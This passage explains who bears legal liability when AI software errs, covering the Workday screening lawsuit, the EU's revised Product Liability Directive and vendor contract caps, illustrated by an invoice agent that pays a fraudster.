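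In a newer American case, a job applicant named Derek Mobley sued the vendor Workday for discrimination. Workday's software helps employers screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. The judge saw no good reason to treat software that makes such decisions differently from people who do. The ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated. If courts accept the theory, a vendor whose software takes over an employee's job may also take over some of the legal duties that come with it.

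The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but a court can presume either one if the technology makes the proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce, which suits a product that changes every few months.

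The directive will do little for the firm with the invoice agent, because only individuals can claim, and only for injuries, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover money that an agent sends to the wrong account. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to help people who sue over careless use of AI, but dropped them in 2025.

The firm's protection therefore depends mostly on its contract with the vendor, and on its insurance if the policy doesn't exclude AI. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. If an agent that costs $30,000 a year sends $2 million to a fraudster, the firm would bear $1.97 million of the loss under such a cap. A clerk who made the same mistake probably couldn't repay the $2 million either. But a large vendor could, so a firm that negotiates a higher cap could recover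 more from an agent's mistake than from an employee's.
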